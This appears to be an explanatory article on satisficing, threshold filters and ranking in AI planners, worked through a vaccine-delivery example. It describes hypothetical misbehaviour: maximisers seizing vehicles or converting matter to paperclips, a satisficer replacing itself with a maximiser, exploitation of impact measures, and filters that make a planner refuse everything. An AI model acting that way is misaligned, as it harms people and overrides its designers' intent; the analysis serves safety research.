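# Filtering plans by thresholds before ranking them in AI planning

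## Satisficing, maximising and why a threshold alone does not pick a plan

An AI planner is a program that compares possible courses of action and takes one. In the textbook design, it scores each course of action and takes the one with the highest score. A planner that filters before ranking first discards every course of action whose expected result is too small, whose success is too uncertain or whose harm is too great. It then chooses among the rest by one further criterion, such as simplicity. This design interests people who work on AI safety because a capable system that maximises its score may take extreme measures for tiny gains, while a system that accepts a good enough result might not.

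Some vocabulary is needed. A *plan* is a course of action the planner could carry out, including what it sets others to do. The *candidate plans* are the ones its search actually generates and evaluates. Its *world model* is its means of predicting, with probabilities, what a plan would lead to. Suppose the planner has to get 100 doses of vaccine to a rural clinic before they spoil, and one candidate plan sends a single refrigerated van. If the world model gives a 96% chance that all 100 doses arrive and a 4% chance that none do, the plan's expected delivery is 0.96 × 100 = 96 doses. (The figures for this example are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

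### Simon's house seller

The idea of settling for good enough comes from the study of human decisions. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from much the same parts: the alternatives open to a person, the smaller set the person considers, the possible outcomes, a probability for each outcome under each alternative, and a pay-off for each outcome. One classical rule of rational choice multiplies each pay-off by its probability, adds up the results for each alternative, and picks the alternative with the largest sum. An agent that follows this rule is a *maximiser*, meaning that it picks the option that scores highest on a stated measure.

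Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations when they face complex choices. He proposed a much cruder rule, in which someone selling a house treats any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The rule does not distinguish $16,000 from $25,000, although a rational seller would prefer the larger sum. Simon defended it partly because offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and partly because a yes-or-no pay-off can be a decent approximation to a finer one. The rule also saves a lot of work. He tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and needed to examine fewer than 100 in each.

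A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option scoring at or above a stated *threshold*. The term "satisficing" comes from a 1956 paper by Simon, though *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the concept back to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Simon wanted to describe how creatures with limited time and knowledge get by, not to make their choices safe, so it would be a bit surprising if his rule made them safe.

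Someone can take less than the most available without being a satisficer. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, the philosopher Chris Tucker contrasts Suzy, who doesn't really care about getting as much of the good as she can, with Mary, who does care but sometimes takes less because getting more would mean giving up something else she values. Only Suzy satisfices. A planner that subtracts the cost of fuel from the value of the doses and picks the plan with the highest net value resembles Mary, and is still a maximiser.

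### Capping the utility is not the same as setting a threshold

In discussions of AI, "satisficing" can mean two different designs. One caps the utility an outcome can have and then maximises expected utility. The other does not cap utility and accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough.

*Mild optimization*, a page from the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the problem with the ceiling. Someone asks a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. The designers give it a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, but the system still has a reason to continue after painting the first, because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so a plan with a higher probability always beats one with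 a lower probability, even when the two are 0.9999 and 0.999. A system that maximises this function will therefore turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so makes it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes and discusses. An agent that reasons properly about evidence never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. Giving it a goal of only a million paperclips therefore doesn't limit its effort, because it should keep making more in case it has miscounted.

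The other design puts the threshold on expected utility. In the pink-car case, the system may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, so the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 no longer matters. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) described a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the target. It then doesn't build more, as a maximiser with unbounded utility would, or obsessively count the ones it has, as a maximiser with bounded utility would.

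Armstrong's threshold applies to an expected number of paperclips, while the pink-car threshold applies to a probability of success. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that his satisficer would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, since the expected number is 10. An agent that maximised the expected value of a paperclip count capped at 9 would turn that gamble down and make nine paperclips. The cap removes the reward for absurd long shots, but the agent is still rewarded for tiny increases in the probability of making all nine. The 0.95 rule for the pink car has both a cap and a threshold, so it avoids both problems.

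Four candidate plans for the vaccine delivery show the difference. The first three either deliver exactly 100 doses or deliver none.

| Plan | Expected doses delivered | Chance that at least 100 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Send one refrigerated van | 96 | 0.96 |
| Send the van with a second van as reserve | 99.8 | 0.998 |
| Close the highway and seize every refrigerated vehicle in the district | 99.99 | 0.9999 |
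| Try to divert a national shipment of 10,000 doses, with one chance in a hundred of success | 100 | 0.01 |

A maximiser of expected doses takes the diversion, which leaves the clinic with nothing 99 times out of 100. If the utility is capped at 1 for a delivery of 100 doses or more, the maximiser closes the highway instead. A satisficer with a threshold of 95 expected doses accepts all four plans, but one that requires a 0.95 chance of at least 100 doses rejects only the diversion.

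### A threshold returns a set of plans

That last satisficer looks like the sensible one, and it still has no reason to prefer the single van to the closed highway. The maximiser's rule picks out one plan except when several tie exactly for first place. The satisficer's rule picks out a set, and with a reachable threshold and a large supply of candidate plans the set will usually be large. *Mild optimization* makes the same complaint about the pink car: the 0.95 rule permits mild plans but does not exclude extreme ones, because a probability of 0.99999999 is also above 0.95. (Replacing itself with a maximiser may be another way for the system to clear the bar.)

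The comments under Armstrong's 2011 post show how easily people overlook that a threshold does not choose among the plans that meet it. One reader imagined a satisficer choosing between 20 paperclips for certain and a 90% chance of an astronomically large number of them, and expected it to take the certain 20. The reply was that both options meet the threshold, so the satisficer is indifferent between them and needs some tie-breaker. Another reader asked what the agent does when it has two ways of satisfying its goal, and suggested that a good enough answer might make a safe satisficer possible.

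Simon had already noticed that his procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory alternative exists nor that there is only one. He added the rule that the chooser takes the first satisfactory alternative evaluated. This works well for the house seller, because offers arrive from the market in a definite order. But Simon admitted that he could not predict which of two routes to a forced mate a chess player would choose, because he had no theory of the order in which players examine moves.

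Like the chess player, an AI planner examines options in an order that depends on its search method. If the search starts from doing nothing and adds one small step at a time, the planner probably finds the single van early and stops there. If it starts with whatever seems most certain to succeed, the planner reaches the highway closure first and chooses it, because it passes the same threshold. A commenter on a later post by Armstrong described satisficers in general as optimisation algorithms with different stopping conditions, and warned that they may keep some of an optimiser's drawbacks.

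Simon also suggested that a person's threshold might rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find, which would tend to leave close to a single satisfactory option. This is plausible as a description of people, but it would be a terrible way to repair the vaccine planner, because tightening the threshold until only one plan passes is a slow way of maximising. Raising the required chance of success from 0.95 to 0.999, for example, leaves only the highway closure.

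In more recent work, the threshold still leaves a choice among options, and agents make that choice in different ways. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) compares learning agents that try to reach a set level of reward. One satisficing agent selects its options deterministically, and another draws them from a probability distribution. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), an agent whose goal is an expected total of at least some number *e* starts out as a form of satisficer. With a single measure to satisfy, the algorithm mixes a "freely" chosen action, which the threshold does not determine, with a suitable amount of a counteracting one.

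Bostrom claimed only that an agent given a 95% probability threshold is not guaranteed to reach it in a humanly intuitive way. The IEET essay reaches no firm view on this, because it is hard to judge how seriously to take outlandish possibilities when the agent is far more capable than any that exists. That uncertainty is fair, but it concerns how often a satisficer would choose an extreme plan. The rule logically allows one, so a designer who wants the single van has to specify it.

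### Minimising disruption among the plans that are good enough

Armstrong reached much the same conclusion in *Defining a limited satisficer* (March 2015), where he called the satisficer underdefined because many pathological behaviours are compatible with it. The definition doesn't guarantee the agent people tend to picture, which does the minimum needed to reach its goal and disrupts the outside world no more than it must. If designers want that behaviour, he argued, they have to define it and then code it.

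A commenter, apparently the user Vaniver, to whom another reader attributes the complaint that Armstrong had left out the threshold, proposed that a full description of a satisficer has three parts: a function *u*(*x*) that measures how desirable a solution *x* is, a threshold *u*<sub>0</sub>, and a sequence in which the agent considers solutions. The agent stops at the first solution in the sequence that reaches the threshold, so the three parts together determine which solution it chooses. The designer specifies the order of the solutions, for which Simon had no theory.

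The commenter then calls a satisficer well-behaved if its sequence runs in ascending order of some measure *n*(*x*) of effort and negative side effects. For an agent that keeps a room at the right level of illumination, adjusting the curtains comes very early in the order. Launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly never get to it. All three might fix the lighting, but the agent adjusts the curtains because it reaches that option first.

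Stopping at the first success in such a sequence amounts to solving a small optimisation problem:

min *n*(*x*) subject to *u*(*x*) > *u*<sub>0</sub>, *x* ∈ *X*

where *X* is the set of all possible solutions. The reasoning is short. Every solution before the stopping point failed the threshold, and every solution after it has an *n* at least as large. So the one the agent stops at has the lowest *n* of all those that pass. (The formula has a strict inequality where the stopping rule accepts a tie with the threshold. Little hangs on it.)

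In the vaccine example, let *u* be the chance that at least 100 doses arrive, and set *u*<sub>0</sub> at 0.95. The single van disturbs the least on any reasonable *n*, and it passes the threshold, so the planner sends it. The highway closure's 0.9999 gives it no advantage, because the planner doesn't use *u* to compare plans that pass. If a bad road cut the single van's chance to 0.93, the planner would consider the two vans next. It would seize vehicles only if every less disruptive plan missed the threshold. Other measures, such as simplicity, could replace *n*.

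One drawback of the proposal, which the commenter acknowledged, is that it requires solving a full minimisation problem, whereas satisficing is attractive partly because it takes little computation. The commenter therefore suggested a looser version in which the sequence only generally increases in effort. This saves computation but weakens the result, because a drastic plan can come before a gentle one, and the agent will stop there if the drastic plan passes.

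It also matters a lot that *n* covers side effects as well as effort. Another commenter observed that people tacitly assume that interfering with the world takes a lot of effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes barely more effort than just making ten paperclips, a satisficer may choose whichever plan it finds first, and an *n* that measured only effort would barely separate them. Armstrong agreed that this was the problem, and said it was why he wanted to penalise such effects directly.

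The agent is now a maximiser again, because it looks for the plan with the lowest *n*. *Mild optimization* raises this worry about systems built to have little impact on the world. A system that drives its measured impact as close to zero as it can tends to exploit even a subtle flaw in the measure. Suppose *n* for the vaccine delivery counts vehicles and fuel. A plan in which the clinic's only nurse walks through the night to fetch the doses then scores better than using the van, provided the world model gives her a 95% chance of getting back in time.

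## How filtering before ranking works

The rule for the room-lighting agent had one threshold. A planner usually needs several, because a plan can deliver plenty of doses on average and still be unreliable or dangerous.

For the vaccine delivery, let *P* be the set of candidate plans. The world model estimates three things about each plan *p*:

- *d*(*p*), the expected number of doses delivered
- *s*(*p*), the probability of success, meaning that all 100 doses arrive
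- *h*(*p*), the probability that somebody comes to serious harm

The designer chooses a minimum for *d*, a minimum for *s* and a maximum for *h*. That maximum is the *harm cap*. The *passing plans* are the ones that meet all three thresholds:

*F* = {*p* ∈ *P* : *d*(*p*) ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>, *s*(*p*) ≥ *s*<sub>min</sub>, *h*(*p*) ≤ *h*<sub>max</sub>}

The planner returns the plan in *F* with the lowest *r*(*p*), where *r* is the *ranking criterion*, the single measure by which it chooses among the passing plans. Here *r* counts the steps in the plan. As an algorithm:

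1. Generate the candidate plans.
2. Estimate *d*, *s*, *h* and *r* for each of them.
3. Discard every plan that misses any threshold. This stage is the *filter*.
4. If no plan is left, return "no plan".
5. Otherwise, return the remaining plan with the fewest steps.

Any plan the planner returns therefore meets every threshold according to the planner's own estimates, and it has no more steps than any other passing plan that the search generated.

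Engineers call this rule the *ε-constraint method*. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) defines it as minimising one objective while putting an upper bound ε on each of the others. The method guarantees only that the solution is *weakly efficient*, meaning that no alternative beats it on every measure, but one may beat it on some measures and tie on the rest. Suppose two plans pass and both take five steps, but one carries a 0.004 chance of serious harm and the other 0.001. The rule may return either, so a designer who cares about the difference can add a tie-breaker.

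### Four ways to deliver the vaccine

Suppose the thresholds are at least 90 expected doses, at least a 0.95 probability of success and at most a 0.01 probability of serious harm. The search generates four plans, with new figures for the vans:

| Plan | Expected doses | Success | Serious harm | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one van | 92 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 3 | fails on success |
| B: van with backup | 97 | 0.97 | 0.004 | 5 | passes |
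| C: helicopter | 99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 4 | fails on harm |
| D: two vans with checks | 98 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 8 | passes |

B and D pass, and B ranks first because it takes five steps and D takes eight. D is slightly better than B on all three filtered measures, but this doesn't affect the ranking because both plans already meet the thresholds. The helicopter plan has the best delivery figures, but they can't make up for the harm it does.

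A planner that maximises expected doses chooses the helicopter, plan C. So does a planner that uses a weighted score such as doses − 100 × harm − steps, which gives 88.8 for A, 91.6 for B, 93 for C and 89.7 for D. Compared with B, the helicopter gains two doses and saves a step, which adds 3 points, while its extra harm subtracts 1.6.

A weight of 100 for harm was too low in this example. At 200, B beats the helicopter by 91.2 to 91.0, and any weight between 187.5 and 1,500 selects B. But the designer would have had to know which plan to pick in order to find that range. A weight of 200 also still lets a large enough benefit outweigh serious harm. A plan certain to cause such harm loses 200 points, so if the plan to divert 10,000 doses were certain to succeed and certain to seriously hurt someone, it would win by thousands of points. The harm cap rejects that plan however many doses it delivers.

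Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a weighted sum is reasonable when all objectives come in comparable units, such as money, but that choosing weights for money, time and carbon emissions takes a lot of domain knowledge and preliminary work. Setting thresholds also takes work, but a person can require "a 95% chance that all the doses arrive" without first deciding how many doses a step is worth.

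### Sometimes no weight works

The vaccine plans might suggest that a filter is just a weighted sum with a well-chosen weight. A smaller example shows that it isn't. Take three plans for some task, all good enough at the task itself, and count only their steps and their probability of harm:

| Plan | Steps | Harm | Steps + *w* × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.010 | 1 + 0.010*w* |
| Y | 6 | 0.005 | 6 + 0.005*w* |
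| Z | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With a harm cap of 0.006, Y and Z pass and the filter picks Y. No weight *w* gives Y the lowest weighted total. Y beats X only if 6 + 0.005*w* < 1 + 0.010*w*, which means *w* > 1000, and beats Z only if 6 + 0.005*w* < 10, which means *w* < 800. The weighted sum picks X when *w* is below 900 and Z when *w* is above 900. At exactly 900, X and Z tie at 10, while Y has 10.5.

This happens even though Y is a sensible compromise. All three plans are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan does at least as well on both measures and better on one. But if we plot steps against harm, Y lies slightly above the straight line from X to Z. At Y's level of harm, the line is at 5.5 steps, and Y takes 6. A planner that is allowed to randomise could reach that point on the line by tossing a coin between X and Z, which would average 5.5 steps with the same probability of harm as Y.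 If Y took 5 steps, any weight between 800 and 1,000 would select it.

The set of Pareto-optimal options is called the *Pareto front*, and Y's problem is common wherever the front bends towards worse values between its endpoints. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports a test on a front of this shape in which the weighted sum switched between the two endpoints as the weights varied and never selected anything in between. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), this tendency to select extreme solutions makes weighted sums problematic when nobody knows the shape of the front in advance. The shape is usually unknown when a planner faces a new task.

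Thresholds don't have this limitation. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* proves that any Pareto-optimal plan wins when the thresholds are set at that plan's own levels. Brooks and Geoffrion, of the RAND Corporation, restate a result H. Everett published in 1963 that a plan that wins on a weighted score also wins under thresholds set at its own levels. This is because a plan with no more harm and fewer steps would also have a lower weighted total, so it would have beaten the winner on the weighted score.

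Everett's abstract for *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls using weights to solve problems with thresholds "fail-safe", because any solution it finds is correct, though it may not find one for every problem. A published reply, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, disputes the label, describing simple cases in which every weighted problem is easy to solve but there seems to be no way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation. In the X, Y, Z example, the only plan under the cap that any weight can find is Z, which takes four more steps than necessary.

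Thresholds aren't necessarily the better way to choose. A weighted sum would let a planner accept a tiny extra risk for a very large saving. A filter rejects a one-step plan with a harm of 0.0101 and sends the van with backup, however much the one-step plan would save. Anthropic uses both approaches in its guidance for its Claude language models. Some limits, such as the ban on helping to make bioweapons, hold whatever the instructions, but Claude should weigh most other harms against benefits. Anthropic argues that fixed limits make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. Numerical thresholds involve the same trade-off, although Claude's limits are written in prose.

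### The planner still maximises

Like the room-lighting agent, a planner that filters first is still a maximiser, and a single score captures its whole rule. Give every plan the score

*V*(*p*) = −*r*(*p*) if *p* passes, and −∞ if *p* misses any threshold

and the planner simply takes the plan with the highest score. It has stopped maximising doses and reliability beyond the point where they are good enough, and it maximises brevity instead, subject to an infinite penalty for failing. All the effort of its search now goes into saving steps. If an error in the world model lets a bad plan through the filter, that plan competes with the good ones on equal terms.

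A large finite penalty often gives the same answer as the filter. The vaccine plans take between three and eight steps, so subtracting 100 points from each failing plan still ranks B first. But the penalty has to exceed any possible difference in steps, which no finite penalty can do if plans can be arbitrarily long. When every plan fails, subtracting 100 from each one still leaves the shortest ranked first, whereas the filter should reject them all. To match the filter, the designer has to add "no plan" as an option that scores below every passing plan and above every failing one.

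The infinite penalty applies to any plan whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.01, not to harm itself. Below that threshold, the filter doesn't distinguish between plans, even if one has a probability of 0.003 and another 0.0099. All four vaccine plans have some chance of seriously hurting someone, so if harm itself counted as −∞, every plan's expected score would be −∞ and the planner would have no basis for choosing between a careful van driver and a reckless one.

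### Strict order, thresholds and slack

Another way to avoid weights is to rank the measures by importance. Under a strict *lexicographic* order, the planner compares plans the way a dictionary orders words, using a less important measure only to choose between plans that tie on every more important one. *Lexicographic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* applies this to programs that learn from several kinds of reward. The program maximises the first reward, then maximises the second among the ways of behaving that maximise the first, and so on.

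Estimates rarely tie exactly, so the top measure almost always decides which plan is chosen. If harm comes first, the vaccine planner sends the single van, because 0.002 is less than 0.003, and ignores the van's poor reliability. If doses come first, it sends the helicopter. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that such an order can be too rigid, since it won't accept a minimal risk even for a large cut in cost.

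Thresholds soften the order by creating ties on purpose. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a donkey standing midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. It can't accept losing either, so it never moves and starves. Their compromise is to minimise the number of stolen dishes, provided the donkey eats enough to live. To compare two ways of behaving, they cut the amount of food off at the survival level. Every behaviour that keeps the donkey alive then scores the same on food, and the thefts decide. (They also describe a weighted sum of food and protected plates, and say they don't want to argue against it.)

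Tercan and Prabhu call the general version *thresholded lexicographic ordering*. It ranks the measures from most to least important, with larger values being better. For every measure except the last, it replaces each value *v* with min(*v*, τ), where τ is that measure's threshold, then compares the results in strict order. If the order is harm, success, doses, steps (with the signs of harm and steps reversed), plans B and D tie on everything but steps, and B wins because it has fewer steps.

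Thresholded lexicographic ordering always gives the same result as the filter when at least one plan meets every threshold, and the order of the thresholds then makes no difference. The two methods differ when no plan meets every threshold. If the harm cap is 0.001, all four vaccine plans exceed it and the filter returns no plan. Thresholded lexicographic ordering still compares their harm and picks A, the single van, because its harm of 0.002 is closest to the cap. A designer who meant the cap as an absolute limit would not want this result.

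Experiments give some evidence about when such orderings are useful. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that weighted sums are fundamentally limited in finding Pareto-optimal policies. In later experiments by Vamplew's group, summarised by Tercan and Prabhu, a learning algorithm with thresholds did significantly better than a weighted sum when most of the solutions lay on the part of the front that weighted sums can't reach. The weighted sum did better when rewards arrived along the way and not only at the end, because the threshold algorithm couldn't take account of rewards it had already received.

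*Slack* replaces the fixed threshold with an allowed loss relative to the best available value. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes", which is a threshold, with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could", which is slack. Wray and colleagues tested slack on route planning for a car that can drive itself only on larger roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, but the planner may add up to 10 seconds of expected travel time to use roads where the car can take over. When the driver is tired, reducing the effort of driving comes first.

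Wray and colleagues also proved that weights can't always reproduce their planner's choices. Their example has four states, and the priority order differs between them. Two of the states require weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3, plus a favorable tie-break, and the other two require the same weights reversed, so no single set of weights works in all four. On an ordinary processor, the lexicographic method took more than twice as long as a weighted sum in seven of the ten cities they tested, and more than four times as long in Austin. For New York City the gap was smaller, at 16,219 seconds against 14,522.

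A planner can also select plan B by using slack. Suppose it compares plans by harm first with a slack of 0.003, then by success with a slack of 0.02, then by steps. The lowest harm is A's 0.002, so the planner keeps the plans with harm up to 0.005, which are A, B and D. The best success among those is D's 0.98, so it keeps B and D. It then selects B because B has fewer steps.

But with slack, whether a plan stays in consideration depends on the other plans. Suppose the search also finds plan E, which uses a boat and has no risk of harm, a 0.97 chance of success and 12 steps. The lowest harm is now zero, so the cut-off falls to 0.003 and B is eliminated. Adding E makes the planner choose D, even though E itself isn't chosen. Under the filter, B still passes and is still chosen. Whether a plan passes the filter depends only on its own estimates, and a new plan can change the choice only by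 being chosen itself.

Filtering with slack always leaves at least one plan, because slack is measured from the best available plan on each measure, and that plan always passes. For the same reason, slack sets no minimum standard. If the helicopter were the only candidate, a planner with slack would send it.

### Small changes in a threshold can change the plan

With a filter, moving a threshold often does nothing at all, and then suddenly a different plan wins. Raising the required probability of success from 0.95 to 0.97 leaves the choice at B. Raising it to 0.975 removes B, and the planner switches to D, with three more steps. The harm cap behaves in the same way if the other thresholds stay where they were:

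| Harm cap | Passing plans | Choice | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or higher | B, C, D | C | 4 |
| 0.004 up to 0.02 | B, D | B | 5 |
| 0.003 up to 0.004 | D | D | 8 |
| below 0.003 | none | no plan | – |

Tightening a threshold can only remove plans, so the number of steps in the chosen plan can only rise or stay the same. How far it rises depends on which plans lie near the threshold, so a designer can't work it out from the rule alone. Lowering the harm cap to 0.001 as a precaution leaves the planner with no plans to choose from.

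Weighted sums can also switch abruptly between very different plans. In the X, Y, Z example, raising *w* from 899 to 901 replaces a one-step plan with a ten-step plan. But the planner's score for the two plans is almost equal at that point, so the switch matters little. When a filter switches from B to D, however, the planner's score drops by three steps at once. The same drop can happen when the thresholds stay fixed and the estimates change. If new data on the roads lowered B's probability of success from 0.97 to 0.949, the planner would reject B outright.

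### When no plan passes

When no plan passes the filter, the planner can still be working correctly, because the candidates may each fail at least one of the designer's thresholds. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) lists this as a known hazard of bounding objectives, because a bound that is too strict makes the problem unsolvable. The designer has to decide in advance what the planner should do when this happens.

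The algorithm above refuses by default. This keeps the thresholds intact, but a planner can refuse far too often. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) describes a filter that could be added to any other decision-maker, such as a language model, to allow only actions whose estimated long-run value for society is high enough. If the world model is inaccurate, fewer and fewer actions can be shown to qualify, until the system refuses to do anything. In *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023), a few map cells with no safe action are enough to leave the robot without a complete policy, unless the designer explicitly adds assumptions that rule those cells out.

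Refusing to return a plan can also cause harm. If the vaccine planner returns no plan, the clinic gets no vaccine. Largely for this reason, Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. The problem is worse for the robot planner when the robot starts in an unsafe state, because the planner finds a solution only if the robot can get back to a safe state within one step.

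If none of the plans it generated passes the thresholds, the planner could search for more before giving up, since one it hasn't considered might pass. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) describes an autonomous ship that must stop a pirate attack and inspect an unidentified object adrift in a shipping lane, but can't do both in time. Once the ship considers sending its aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, it can plan to deal with the pirates first and return to the object later.

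Alternatively, the planner can ask a person. It should then report which thresholds each plan missed and by how much, because the person needs details such as "D misses the harm cap by 0.002" to decide whether to approve a plan. Asking only works if someone is available before the doses spoil. It also puts pressure on that person to approve the plan that comes closest to meeting the thresholds, though having a person approve it may still be better than letting the planner do so.

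If nobody can answer in time, the planner can relax the thresholds in an order the designer fixed beforehand. In Tercan and Prabhu's procedure, the planner starts with only the most important threshold and keeps adding the next most important until no plan can meet them all. They reject an earlier method that ignores the most badly violated constraints first, because it doesn't consider how important each constraint is.

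The order of the thresholds matters a great deal. Suppose the harm cap is 0.0025 and the other thresholds are unchanged, so again no plan meets them all. If harm comes first, only A meets the cap, but it fails the success threshold. The planner therefore keeps the cap, drops the success threshold and sends the single van. If harm comes last, B, C and D all meet the success and dose thresholds, but none meets the cap. If the planner then ignores the cap and ranks the plans by number of steps, it sends the helicopter, the most dangerous of the four plans. If it instead gets as close to the cap as it can, as thresholded lexicographic ordering would, it picks D, which exceeds the cap by only 0.0005.

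A fixed order also can't settle a conflict between two instances of the same requirement. In another scenario from Jones and colleagues, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the autonomous ship can reach only one. It has the same duty to all four, so ranking duties by importance doesn't help. Jones and colleagues have the ship temporarily treat the duty as a cost and go where it expects to prevent the most loss in ransom. In 1,000 simulated attacks, this did better than going to the nearest ship or the one with the highest ransom.

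Weighing costs can also fail. When Jones and colleagues applied it to a search for a sailor lost overboard, the ship sometimes spotted the sailor and then turned for home to save fuel. A policy that never abandons a sailor after spotting one performed almost as well overall. The researchers designed these scenarios themselves and didn't study what people would decide, so the results illustrate the problem more than they establish a remedy. The vaccine planner would face the pirate version if two clinics each needed 100 doses and there was only one van, because no ordering of doses, success and harm would determine which clinic should get the van.

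## Setting thresholds on expected outcome, confidence and harm

Whether any plan passes depends on the level of each threshold and on exactly what it measures. Each of the vaccine planner's three thresholds would let through some terrible plans if used alone.

### A minimum on the expected outcome

The plan to divert a national shipment met its dose threshold through a small chance of a huge result, and other combinations of probability and size would also meet it. A lottery that delivers *N* doses with probability *q*, and otherwise nothing, has an expected delivery of *qN*, so it meets a minimum of 90 expected doses whenever *N* is at least 90/*q*.

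| Chance of winning | Prize that gives 90 expected doses | Chance that the clinic gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 99.9999% |

A designer can block these lotteries by giving no credit for doses beyond the hundredth. A minimum on the average then also limits the chance of a very low delivery. If a plan has probability *p* of delivering fewer than 50 doses, its average is below 50*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 50*p*, so an average of 90 requires *p* to be under 0.2. But a plan that always delivers exactly 90 doses also passes, even though it never delivers 100. If all 100 patients need a dose, the designer also has to set a minimum on the probability of delivering all 100.

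In the vaccine example, that second minimum makes the first one redundant. Any plan with a 0.95 chance of delivering all 100 doses has an expected delivery of at least 95 doses, so it always meets the minimum of 90.

The minimum on the expected outcome matters more when failures can differ in size. Suppose a plan to deliver 100 doses has a 0.96 chance of success and a 0.04 chance of ruining the district's cold store, which holds 5,000 doses. If the outcome is doses delivered minus doses lost, its expected value is 96 − 200 = −104. The plan still passes the success threshold, and it also passes the harm cap if nobody gets hurt. A planner with only a success threshold would ignore how bad the failures are, because the probability of success measures only how often a plan fails.

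### Two senses of confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability of reaching the target according to a particular world model, such as the 0.97 for the van with backup. It can also mean how much to trust the model that produced that figure. A model based on three deliveries in the dry season might produce the same figure as one based on 3,000 deliveries in all weathers.

Suppose the planner has two models of a shortcut over an old bridge. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.8, the bridge is sound and the probability of serious harm is 0.001. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.2, floods have weakened the bridge and the probability is 0.04. The average is

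0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.0088

which meets the harm cap of 0.01. Under the second model alone, the shortcut is four times over the cap.

If the weights are right, the average is the correct probability of harm for a single trip. But the shortcut passes only if the second model's weight is below about 0.23, and the planner may have no good way to tell whether that weight should be 0.2 or 0.25.

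A stricter designer could require a plan to meet the cap under every model. This rejects the shortcut whatever the weights, but it also means that one implausible model can rule out every plan. If somebody adds a model in which any journey carries a 0.02 risk of serious harm, the planner will never send a van. A compromise is to require that the models under which a plan meets the cap have a combined weight of at least, say, 0.95. The shortcut fails this test because it meets the cap under models with a combined weight of only 0.8. The compromise is less sensitive to strange models, though it still needs weights.

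### Robust satisficing

Some researchers prefer not to weight the models at all. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that many decisions involve "radical uncertainty", where probabilities can't meaningfully be attached to the outcomes. They imagine a seventeen-year-old choosing between half a dozen colleges. The standard advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the scores are guesses, the student's priorities may change, and nobody can predict whether she will get on with her roommate.

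They recommend *robust satisficing* instead: decide what would be good enough, then choose the option that stays good enough under the widest range of errors. An option's *robustness* is the largest error in the best estimate that still leaves the outcome acceptable. For a plan *p*, this is

robustness(*p*) = the largest *α* such that *p* meets the threshold in every case within distance *α* of the best estimate

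Someone saving for retirement could choose the investment with the highest expected value. A robust satisficer who needs $1 million would instead choose the one that will produce that amount under the widest range of conditions, which may well be a different investment.

Simon's house seller settles for a good enough offer because people have limited time and brainpower, whereas Schwartz and colleagues think that even someone with unlimited processing capacity should satisfice when information is lacking. Robust satisficing also differs from *minimax*, which chooses the option with the best worst-case result. A robust satisficer wants an acceptable result in as many circumstances as possible, and may accept a dreadful result in the worst one.

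Schwartz and colleagues claim that none of this requires probabilities. If Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them than Swarthmore can before she has nobody to study with. The comparison is easy because the error is of the same kind at both colleges and is measured in the same units.

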